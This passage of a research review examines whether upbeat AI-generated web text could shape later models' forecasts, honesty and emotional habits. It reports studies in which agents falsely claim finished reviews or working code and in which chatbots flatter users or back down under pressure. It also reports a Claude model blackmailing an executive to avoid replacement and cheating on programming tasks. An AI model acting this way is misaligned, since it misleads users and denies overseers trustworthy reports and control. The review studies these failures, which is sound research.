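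Biased forecasts can still be useful. In *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs*, Sabat (2026) found that tuned models were more bullish about shares than human investors on Reddit, but the models' more bullish replies tended to precede higher returns over the next one to five days.

### Models' forecasts of their own success

Evidence that models overrate themselves is much more consistent. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 coding tasks before trying it, and every model overestimated its success rate. *Blind Spots* (2026) found the same with newer models on command-line tasks. The forecasts were too high by 13 points for GLM-5.2 and 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Models can still overrate themselves after finishing the work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*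 (2026), a Gemini agent estimated afterward that it had succeeded 77 percent of the time, but its actual success rate was 22 percent.

Success is good news for the model's user, so this counts as a lean towards good news. But cheerfulness may not be the cause. A model that can't tell hard tasks from easy ones and always answers 60 percent will look overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. *Blind Spots* partly fits this explanation. On a harder set of tasks, the models' forecasts fell, but by less than their success rates, so the gaps grew by 2 or 3 points.

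### How the best bots did in 2026

A large bias towards good news should make a model's forecasts worse, but the best forecasting bots are now very good. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots finished 1.25 points per question behind, down from 20.03 a year earlier. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the gap then fell to 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935).

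Other contests have had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July, compares models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held three of the top five places in the summer Metaculus Cup on August 20. AI systems later took the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

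These results rule out a large lean in the best systems, but not a small one. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. A constant lean of *b* adds *b*² to the score. In Spiro's study, GPT-4o's lean of 0.118 accounted for 0.014 of its 0.183 score. The human forecasters scored 0.084, so the lean explains only about a seventh of the difference between the two scores. A lean of 3 percentage points would add less than 0.001.

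The bots are also more than plain chatbots. Metaculus prompts its own bots to describe one scenario leading to "no" and one leading to "yes", and reminds them that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That should counteract a lean towards "yes". Many entrants also combine several forecasts. The tournaments show that a system built on these models can forecast well, but someone who casually asks a chatbot about a business plan gets none of these corrections.

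### Guessing, and what post-training can override

Post-training may matter more to a model's confidence than its corpus does. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess instead of declining to answer when they can't answer a factual question correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) put the rate at 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

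Scoring rules used in training could easily produce differences this large. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, it should guess only when it has a better than even chance of being right. With a penalty of three points, that threshold rises to 75 percent.

The companies probably all draw heavily on the same public web, so its upbeat tone can't easily explain a range from 4 to 59 percent. This argument isn't conclusive, because the companies don't publish their corpora and Artificial Analysis ran the models at different effort settings. Guessing is also different from optimism, since a model that guesses and adds that it is only 20 percent sure may be well calibrated.

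Later training can change a model's forecasts. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) found that a model predicted that recent share returns would continue, and corrected this with fine-tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that tuning on human feedback distorts a model's internal probabilities. A developer could therefore remove a bias that came from the corpus or introduce a new one.

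### The untested link from corpus to forecasts

Upbeat training text could affect a later model's forecasts in two ways. First, it could leave out facts. Suppose 40 of 100 new companies survive, and upbeat articles cover all 40 survivors but only half of the 60 failures. A model trained on those articles would learn about 70 companies, of which 57 percent survived, rather than the true 40 percent. Second, the wording alone could have an effect if articles cover all 100 companies but describe them so warmly that the model associates new companies with success.

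The brokerage firm Interactive Brokers summarises a study in which ChatGPT was more optimistic than the Chinese model DeepSeek about Chinese companies. The gap disappeared for invented companies with balanced media coverage, and ChatGPT's bias vanished when its prompt included negative news from Chinese media. This suggests that ChatGPT's training data contained too little of the bad news, but the two models come from different developers and differ in much more than their training data.

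Evidence for the second comes only from prompting experiments. Khaybullina (2026), in *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, wrote artificial earnings announcements and varied the tone of a comment that contained no information. In five of six small models, the tone changed the answer more than whether the company had beaten its earnings forecast did. But a model that reacts to a cheerful comment in a prompt won't necessarily become more optimistic after training on millions of cheerful pages.

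Nobody seems to have tested whether the tone of a corpus changes a later model's calibration. The experiment proposed earlier, with upbeat and neutral versions of the same facts, could test this if it added one more corpus that leaves out some of the bad news. Researchers would ask each model, before and after post-training, to forecast good and bad events from after its corpus ended. If two models' forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points on a single question, 1,000 questions would be enough to estimate the average difference with a standard error of about half a point. The harder problem is that models small enough to train several times from scratch may forecast too badly for researchers to learn much about large models from them.

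## Do upbeat models report bad news honestly?

Language models often fail to report bad news, especially about their own unfinished work, but there is little evidence that a cheerful tone causes this. In the closest thing to a causal test, training models to sound warmer made them less accurate. A later study disputes that warmth caused the drop, though its results are mixed.

### Tact and omission

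A report of bad news fails its reader if it leaves out an unfavourable fact that the reader needs, softens the fact until it no longer seems to matter, or buries it where few people will look. Tact changes the wording but keeps the facts. Suppose that a new painkiller works no better than a placebo in a trial and seems to harm some patients' livers. Here are a tactful summary and a misleading one, both invented:

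- **Tactful:** We warmly thank the 400 patients who generously took part. Their pain eased just as much on a placebo as on the drug, and 12 percent of those taking the drug had abnormal liver tests, compared with 2 percent on the placebo.
- **Misleading:** We thank the 400 patients who took part. Their pain eased during the trial, and 88 percent of those taking the drug had normal liver tests.

Everything in the misleading summary is true, but most readers would conclude that the drug works and is fairly safe. A sentiment score can't detect this problem. A word list that counts "warmly" and "generously" as positive would rate the tactful summary as more positive than the misleading one, and without those two words the scores would probably be about the same. To tell the summaries apart, someone has to list the important facts in the trial results and check whether each summary states every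 fact prominently and without understating it.

### Summaries

Few studies check summaries this way. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared the framing of Amazon reviews and news interviews with that of models' summaries. Llama models and GPT-3.5 changed the framing in 14.5 to 16 percent of cases, and the small Phi-3-mini changed it in 34.5 percent. For news interviews, 7.3 to 8.6 percent of summaries made neutral material negative, and at least 8.9 percent made negative material neutral. So the models softened some bad news but also made some neutral news sound worse. The models are all several generations old, and a change of framing doesn't show that the summary left out any facts.

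The summarisation study by Krasitskii and colleagues also suggests a general loss of emotional words more than a selective loss of negative ones. They estimated how strongly the penalty for departing from the original model suppressed different kinds of words, and got −0.34 for negative words, −0.31 for positive ones and −0.12 for neutral ones. Suppressing positive and negative words about equally can still do harm if the lost words are warnings.

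*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) provides mild evidence that AI summaries don't leave out findings. The specialists cited an "absence of errors and omissions" as a feature of the summaries they suspected were AI-written. But even a specialist may not notice a missing fact without rereading the original papers. The evidence on summaries is too thin to show whether current models drop negative findings more often than people do.

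### Reviews and feedback

Peer reviewers often have to tell authors that their work isn't good enough. Much of the evidence on AI reviewers comes from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference where reviewers score papers from 0 to 10. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona and colleagues estimated that at least 15.8 percent of the ICLR reviews they analysed were AI-assisted. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), scores in AI-assisted reviews were about 0.14 points higher than in human reviews of the same papers, and these reviews raised the probability of acceptance by 3.1 percent.

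Abdulhai and colleagues found a larger gap in 18,000 reviews from ICLR 2026, where AI-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43 and human ones gave 4.13. They call this 10 percent higher, but by their figures it is about 7 percent. The two groups of reviews may not have covered the same papers, and reviewers who use a model to write their reviews may already be more lenient than those who don't.

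Two teams avoided this problem by having models review papers that people had also reviewed. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, used 300 papers, and Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, used 50. The scores for rejected papers matter most here, because those authors needed to hear bad news:

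| Study | AI reviewer | AI score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (medians) | GPT-5.4 | 4 | 4 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 4 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 4 |
| Fichtl and colleagues (means) | GPT-5 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| | Qwen3 | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| | Llama 4 | 8.0 | 3.7 |

Generous scoring is common but not universal. GPT-5.4 and Claude were harsher than people on the papers the conference chose for talks. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 may come from the newer model or from the instructions, since Fichtl and colleagues had their models fill in the review form one field at a time.

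A review can include serious criticism and still give a generous score, as GPT-5's reviews did. GPT-5 raised a median of 36 concerns per paper, compared with 11 for a human reviewer. It covered 46 percent of the human concerns classed as essential and 12 percent of the minor ones. When Fichtl and colleagues adjusted for the number of concerns, its coverage was about as good as one human reviewer's. However, an author might struggle to find a fatal flaw among 36 concerns.

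Llama 4 and Qwen3 did worse on both measures. They covered only 22 and 26 percent of the essential concerns, and their scores barely differed between accepted and rejected papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real reviews. Fully AI-written reviews gave higher scores to papers of every quality, and those scores differed little between good and weak papers.

AI reviewers may also penalise authors who write about problems. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave lower scores to human-written papers with more negative keywords in their abstracts. They gave higher scores to AI-written papers, whose tone stayed positive however many of these keywords they contained. This could give authors a reason to describe limitations in positive terms, although the papers' subjects may explain some of this pattern.

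Outside peer review, *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) tests feedback and advice in conversations where a simulated user keeps pushing for a favourable answer. It scores honesty and tact separately. Under one of the honesty rules, a reply fails if it opens by saying that a draft looks good and hides the main objection among minor edits.

Across 390 conversations designed to test honesty, failure rates for eight recent models ranged from 26.2 percent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers favoured scenarios that one of the eight, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had already failed. About 94 percent of the failures came after the first reply, and the most common was giving in to pressure. So a model may state the bad news at first and take it back when the user objects.

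Users can reward this behaviour. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in *Science* in which chatbots were 49 percent more likely than people to affirm a user's point of view. Participants preferred the flattering models even when those models gave bad advice, so a company that tunes its chatbot on users' choices could make it less likely to disagree.

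### Agents' reports of their own work

The clearest failures involve agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as file readers and command lines. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five reviewing jobs, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. Each model could process all the files at once. The researchers asked the agents to report the scope of their review and compared each report with a log of what the agent had read.

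In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though a file counted as opened if the agent saw one distinctive line from it. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete. It didn't mention the gap in 27.5 percent and admitted it in 19.6 percent. Agents that made false claims missed 58.2 percent of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that opened every file.

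Smyth and colleagues made these jobs unusually demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real, everyday programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2 percent of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them, 69.3 percent overstated success. One agent said its change ensured that database tables would exist, but its code was discarding every command meant to create them.

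The 69.3 percent figure may be too high for agents' errors in general, because users are especially likely to notice when something that supposedly works doesn't. Still, these errors make more work for users, who sent an average of 4.3 more messages to sort out a disputed claim.

A cheerful tone is a poor explanation for any of this, since "All 40 files reviewed" is a flat statement. Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate of dishonesty and the highest rate of coldness in Pulipaka and colleagues' conversations, yet it misled the user in 62 of its 82 incomplete reviews, mostly by not mentioning that the review was incomplete. One model can't settle the question, but this result shows that bluntness with users doesn't guarantee candour about unfinished work.

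Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful. They note that OpenAI gave this explanation for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. This may have helped, but the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews.

### Training models to be warmer

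The studies so far observe models as they are, so they can't separate the effect of tone from everything else in a model's training. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests tone directly. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o make the chatbot's replies warmer without changing their content. They trained five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies, then compared each model with its original version.

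The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points, rising to 11 when the user stated a wrong belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describe the harder conditions.

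The errors include softened corrections. Ordinary models' answers state that coughing does not stop a heart attack, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's page on the study (2026). A warm model's answer instead began, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

To check whether the training itself caused the errors, the researchers also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Shorter answers explained little of the warm models' increase in errors, which was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect. The published version has a better control than the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which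 had cold versions of only two models. The published results are slightly less uniform, with the cold models doing significantly better than the warm ones in 79 percent of comparisons, down from about 90 percent in the preprint.

The study is limited as evidence about upbeat text in two ways. Its definition of warmth includes validating language, so the training may partly have taught models to agree. Warmth also differs from positive valence, since "I'm so sorry" is warm but sad.

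Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) got a different result with a neutral control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, using either warm rewrites or the original replies. On the three sets of questions that both teams used, every trained model did worse than before training, and the warm versions scored within half a percentage point of the neutral ones on average. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage came mainly from training on chat data that was unlike the test questions.

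This weakens the case against warmth but doesn't overturn it. The neutral replies came from an older ChatGPT, while the warm ones had been rewritten, so the two sets may have differed in quality as well as tone. Extra training of any kind may also harm small models more. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was the only one of Ibrahim and colleagues' models that lost general knowledge.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues used training examples closer to the test questions. One version was warm throughout, and the other was warm only for emotional support. A test called MASK finds out what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else:

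| Model | Honesty before training | Warm throughout | Warm only for emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Warm training lowered honesty in all three models. The test has only 125 questions, so Qwen3's drop could be chance, but Llama's is too large for that. However, in the first experiment, the warm models scored higher on this test than the neutral ones. Indiscriminate warmth can probably make a model less honest, but the effect depends on the rest of the training.

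### Evidence that honesty can survive

Models can be much blunter when asked. Pulipaka and colleagues reran their conversations with a system prompt that put accuracy first. Honesty failures fell from 27.4 to 3.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4 to 7.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But responses became less tactful, and Gemini's tact failures rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent. A prompt that asked for both honesty and warmth cut honesty failures by roughly half or more in the four models tested, without making them less tactful.

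The researchers wrote that last prompt with their own scoring rules in mind, so it may work less well elsewhere, but it still shows that a model can deliver bad news warmly. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI reversed a change to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about sycophancy.

On the web as a whole, Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the monthly share of AI text and the rate of factual errors (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27). This is weak reassurance, partly because the sample was small. Fifty people checked claims from five articles each, so the study covered at most 250 articles, or about eight a month. The study also counted a claim as an error only if reliable evidence contradicted it. By that measure, the misleading summary of the painkiller trial contains no errors, because every claim in it is true.

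### What successor models might learn

A later model might learn from such text that bad news is rare, or that writers always soften it. Part of this is well supported, since base models learn from their training corpus how often things are said. Some of the text they learn from already contains little bad news. *Mapping the maturation of TCM as an adjuvant to radiotherapy* (2026) examined abstracts on traditional Chinese medicine used alongside cancer treatment. In each of three periods, researchers framed at least 70 percent of their results positively and at most 18 percent negatively. AI text could add to this shortage, which people created. For example, about 21 percent of ICLR's public reviews for 2026 were almost entirely AI-written.

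The warmth experiments also offer some indirect support. Supervised fine-tuning and base training both teach a model to predict text, so if fine-tuning on warm replies can make a model less accurate, base training on a lot of warm text might too. But Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models on those replies at the end of training, when a small set of examples can have an outsized effect.

It is conjecture that later models would report bad news less honestly as a result. Softening is visible in the wording, so a model can learn it from any page that does it. Omission is harder to learn, because a summary that leaves out the liver tests looks just like a summary of a trial with no liver problems. A model could learn to leave them out only if its training data also contained the full results and linked them to the summary. Without those results, it might learn something false about the drug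 but still accurately summarise any report a user gives it.

Post-training may affect how honestly models report bad news more than the tone of web text does. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to have little effect on post-training, which mostly uses newly generated data. If agents make false reports because training rewards apparent success, web text full of plainly stated failures wouldn't stop them, and upbeat web text may add little to the problem.

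The proposed experiment with matched corpora could test this directly. Researchers would give each model the same reports of failed trials, ask for summaries, and count how many of the unfavourable facts appear in each summary.

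## What emotional habits could successor models learn?

The content of a model's training data can change how the model behaves, and its internal representations of emotions influence its choices. But nobody has shown that more upbeat web text would change a later model's emotional habits. The most detailed study of emotion inside a chatbot found that post-training had made it gloomier.

### Which feeling fits which situation

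For a text model, an emotional norm is a learned expectation about which feeling fits a situation, such as grief after a death or alarm at a smell of gas. These norms affect what the model writes and how well it interprets what people write. Someone who writes "the landlord's letter came today" may be desperate without saying so, and a model can recognise this only if it has learned how people usually feel about eviction.

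Cheerful AI text changes which emotions a model learns to expect in a situation only if it pairs that situation with different emotions than human text does. Suppose that 80 percent of human pages about a death in the family express grief, but only 40 percent of AI pages on the subject do. If AI wrote 24 percent of these pages, the overall share expressing grief would fall to about 70 percent, and a base model would learn to expect grief less often. If AI instead added millions of cheerful hotel descriptions, the average tone of the corpus would become more positive, but the pages about death would stay the same, so the model should still learn to expect grief in them as often as before. A sentiment score for the whole corpus could rise in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

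Today's models already differ from people in their emotional norms. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave six models a questionnaire that 598 European American and Latin American people had answered about how strongly they would express 12 emotions in four everyday situations. The European Americans said they would express emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger, more strongly than emotions that draw people together, such as friendliness and guilt. When the models played European Americans, all six did the reverse, and among the emotions that draw people together, they favoured positive ones over negative ones by more than people did.

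The models also gave nearly the same answers each time, whereas people's answers varied widely. A successor trained on such text might learn one standard reaction where people have several. But the researchers tested only tuned models and asked for ratings, so the results don't show whether the corpus or the tuning caused the difference, or whether it would appear in a story or blog post.

### Changing what a corpus says about AI

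The best causal evidence that a corpus can shape a model's character comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the material about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 percent of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

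The researchers then gave each base model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. The misaligned action might involve deceiving the developers, seeking power or avoiding a shutdown. They had based the invented documents on 2,671 of the scenarios, which came from articles and similar material, and kept back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

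| Material about AI in the corpus | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook results are more persuasive than the article results. Each article scenario had about 2,800 matching documents about well-behaved AI, so a good score there could partly reflect familiarity. The textbook scenarios had no such documents, and the improvement on them was almost as large.

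The effect weakened after post-training but didn't disappear. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. That 25-point gap was down from 36 points before post-training.

This experiment varied what the text said about AI, not the emotional tone of ordinary writing. The documents about well-behaved AI weren't necessarily cheerful, and many described an AI that considers doing something harmful and then decides against it. A story about a machine that accepts being shut down could help a model behave well and still get a low sentiment score. The study shows that a small share of a corpus can affect a model's character. That makes an effect of tone more plausible, but the study didn't measure one.

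Models also don't simply copy the behaviour they read about. After post-training, the model that had learned from documents about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour might make it easier to correct in post-training. They trained only one model of each kind, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

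The effect may also be narrower than these figures suggest. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers added the documents after base training, then trained the model on reasoning tasks. Documents about well-behaved AI still gave the best results on the original scenarios, though the differences were smaller. On most of the more realistic chat tests, documents about good and bad behaviour had similar effects, and both did at least as well as adding no documents. On tests of agents, the three versions of the model scored about the same on average.

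OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of these documents, compared with 5.5 billion in the main original experiment, so a larger set might have had a more lasting effect. Still, if documents explicitly about AI have so little effect on realistic tasks, a slightly warmer tone in recipes and company profiles might have even less.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

A model needs some internal representation of emotions to predict what people will write. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for these representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories that conveyed the emotion without naming it. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions.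 They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. This left an emotion vector for each word, which is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to an emotion such as "desperate".

The vectors respond to what a situation means as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user writes that they feel great, have taken some Tylenol, and would like help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000 but kept the message just as cheerful, the "terrified" vector became more active. This habit of reacting to danger in a cheerful message would matter if successors learned from upbeat text, because people in danger don't always sound frightened.

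The researchers then steered the model by adding a vector to its internal activity, or subtracting one, as it ran. In one scenario, an AI email assistant learns that a company plans to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of runs. Adding a modest amount of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72 percent, and adding the same amount of the "calm" vector lowered it to zero.

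Steering also changed how often the model cheated on programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. The rate was about 5 percent with "desperate" strongly suppressed and 70 percent with it strongly increased. In one example, the model cheated with "desperate" increased, but its written reasoning sounded composed, so a sentiment score for the text wouldn't have detected the change.

These results don't support the idea that making a model more cheerful generally improves its behaviour. Steering the model towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so valence alone can't explain the reduction. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence, but the model steered towards "loving" called the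 paintings "a profound gift". This fits the finding that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate.

None of this shows that the model feels anything, or that upbeat text would have the same effect as steering. Steering directly changes a model's activity while it runs, whereas training text changes what the model learns about when people are happy, calm or desperate.

### A gloomier model after post-training

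Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the vectors' activity in the base model and the finished chatbot. They measured it just before each reply, when it predicts the reply's emotional tone well. Their prompts included neutral questions and difficult messages, such as one from a user who has stopped talking to friends and now relies on the chatbot.

After post-training, "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad" were more active. "Playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic" were less active, but so were "spiteful" and "obstinate". The changes were similar for neutral and difficult questions (correlation 0.90), though somewhat larger for the difficult ones. Some replies also became blunter. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base model replied that it was flattered, while the post-trained model disagreed and said the praise made it "a bit uncomfortable".

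This doesn't fit well with the idea that each generation of models will be more cheerful than the last. The simple model of tone described earlier assumes that tuning makes a model's text more positive than its training corpus. For these prompts, tuning seems to have done the opposite. If Claude wrote web pages in the same tone, they would make a later corpus slightly gloomier.

However, the tone of a chatbot's answers about itself may have little to do with the tone of the product descriptions it writes. The study covers one model, and Anthropic may have trained it specifically to resist flattery. The model lost both enthusiasm and spite, which suggests calm more than sadness. Similarly, post-training reduced conflict and surprise in the OLMo stories without adding much warmth.

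The researchers found that the same emotion vectors represent the feelings of users, fictional characters and the chatbot itself. They also conclude that the model largely inherited these vectors from base training. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) supports this conclusion by recovering similar dimensions of emotion in a base Gemma model, although all the materials were in English. Upbeat web text could therefore affect these representations before post-training begins. The matched-corpora experiment proposed earlier could test this.

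### Feelings about gains and losses

Marks and Vollberg's study of how models rate winning and losing money is a more specific test of an emotional norm. It covers the base model described earlier and nine tuned models, eight of which generally shared the base model's lean towards gains. On the scale from −50 to +50, Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of up to £2 at about +38 on average, but losses of the same size at only about −10.

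The lean towards gains depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When two of the models rated all the amounts in a single list, their ratings became nearly proportional to the money. The lean disappeared in GPT-5 nano and reversed slightly in Kimi K2.5. It also largely disappeared when models chose between a gamble and a guaranteed amount. In such choices, people typically give a loss about twice as much weight as an equal gain, while estimates for the models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 times. A model can therefore describe feelings in oddly positive terms without showing the same lean in its decisions.

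Marks and Vollberg suggest two possible causes of the models' lean towards positive words. Tuning may favour positive language, or models may learn the lean from human writing, which has it too. The base model's results point towards the second cause, but only 62 percent of its simulated participants showed the lean, and the provider withdrew the model before the researchers could repeat the test with improved prompts. If human writing is the cause, more upbeat AI text in a training corpus could strengthen the lean.

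### The case for a kinder corpus

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) presents training data as a promising way to improve models' emotional habits, and proposes selecting text that shows resilience under pressure, composed empathy, and warmth with appropriate boundaries. The steering results make this plausible, since a model that associates failed software tests with calm persistence might cheat less than one that associates them with desperation. The results for documents about well-behaved AI also suggest that adding good examples can work better than removing bad ones.

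But an upbeat web would supply very different text. A story about resilience needs something to go wrong, and a story about empathy needs someone who is suffering. An advert that describes every kitchen as delightful has neither. A corpus could therefore become more positive while containing fewer examples of people coping well with bad news.

Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model to suppress all negative emotion could leave it unable to respond properly to worrying situations, or teach it to hide its internal states. Their warning mainly concerns post-training, but a corpus without fear or anger might also leave a model unable to respond properly to such situations.

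### Would a narrower corpus make models worse at recognising distress?

The closest tests concern toxic language, which is only a rough stand-in for distress. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on differently filtered corpora. The models trained on data most heavily filtered for toxicity wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising it. The model best at recognising toxic language was trained on a corpus with the *least* toxic pages removed.

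Removing books, which are less obviously harmful, had a similar effect. When the researchers left them out, about 7 percent of the corpus, toxic output fell by 6.2 percent and recognition by 1.3 percent. Books contain both strong language and much of the best writing about misery, so a filter aimed at one might easily remove the other. The researchers also compared versions of a corpus collected between 2013 and 2022 and found that web text from later years had slightly higher sentiment and lower toxicity. Part of the shift towards a more positive corpus therefore happened before ChatGPT.

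Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, ran a more controlled version of this test. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up as much as 25 percent of the corpus. Models trained on more 4chan posts were better at detecting toxic language. Their own writing was more toxic before steering, but a moderate share of these posts made the toxicity easier to remove by steering. This may be because a model trained on few examples of abuse mixes it up internally with other things, so suppressing the abuse also damages something useful.

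This is fairly good evidence that a model needs to be trained on hostile language to recognise it. It is less clear whether the same is true of grief, fear or a quiet warning. Insults often have distinctive words, but the message about the landlord's letter has none. A model might need more examples to recognise that kind of distress, or it might need fewer because so much fiction, news and history describes people in trouble.

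Evidence on other emotions is indirect and doesn't fit the simple idea that models handle common emotions best. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) classified 10 million web documents and found that most were neutral or happy. They then asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model factual questions about passages with different emotional tones. It answered 48 percent correctly for neutral passages, 36 percent for happy ones, 34 percent for sad ones and 31 percent for angry ones. It scored slightly higher on disgusted and sarcastic passages than on happy ones, even though those tones are rarer, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the results. The passages may also have differed in difficulty, and factual questions don't test whether a model notices that someone needs help.

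Developers may be able to keep a broad corpus and still get good behaviour. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) kept harmful documents in the training data and had a model add short first-person comments reflecting a set of written values. They also added comments to an equal amount of harmless text, so the trained model wouldn't learn to comment only on harmful material. In models with 3 billion parameters, the comments improved resistance to harmful requests more than removing the harmful documents did. Developers could similarly add a sensible response to despairing text instead of deleting it.

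Those comments influenced the models' values most when they appeared throughout base training. On a test of moral dilemmas, including them throughout beat adding them only near the end by about 4 percentage points in a smaller model and 19 in the larger one. By contrast, Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents in the last 1 percent of base training worked almost as well as including them throughout. Developers may struggle to correct habits that a model picked up from the web if early text has a special influence, but they could do so with a little training at the end if late text works just as well.

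AI text on the web is also less drastic than a filter, because it dilutes human text instead of deleting it. Suppose that 5 percent of human pages express distress and no AI pages do. If AI pages make up 24 percent of the total, the share expressing distress falls to 3.8 percent. The number of distressed pages stays the same if developers simply add the AI pages to their existing corpus. A model should still see enough of them to recognise distress, though it might express distress less often. Developers who remove angry or despairing pages could damage recognition more, but nobody seems to have tested dilution or removal with grief, fear or warnings.
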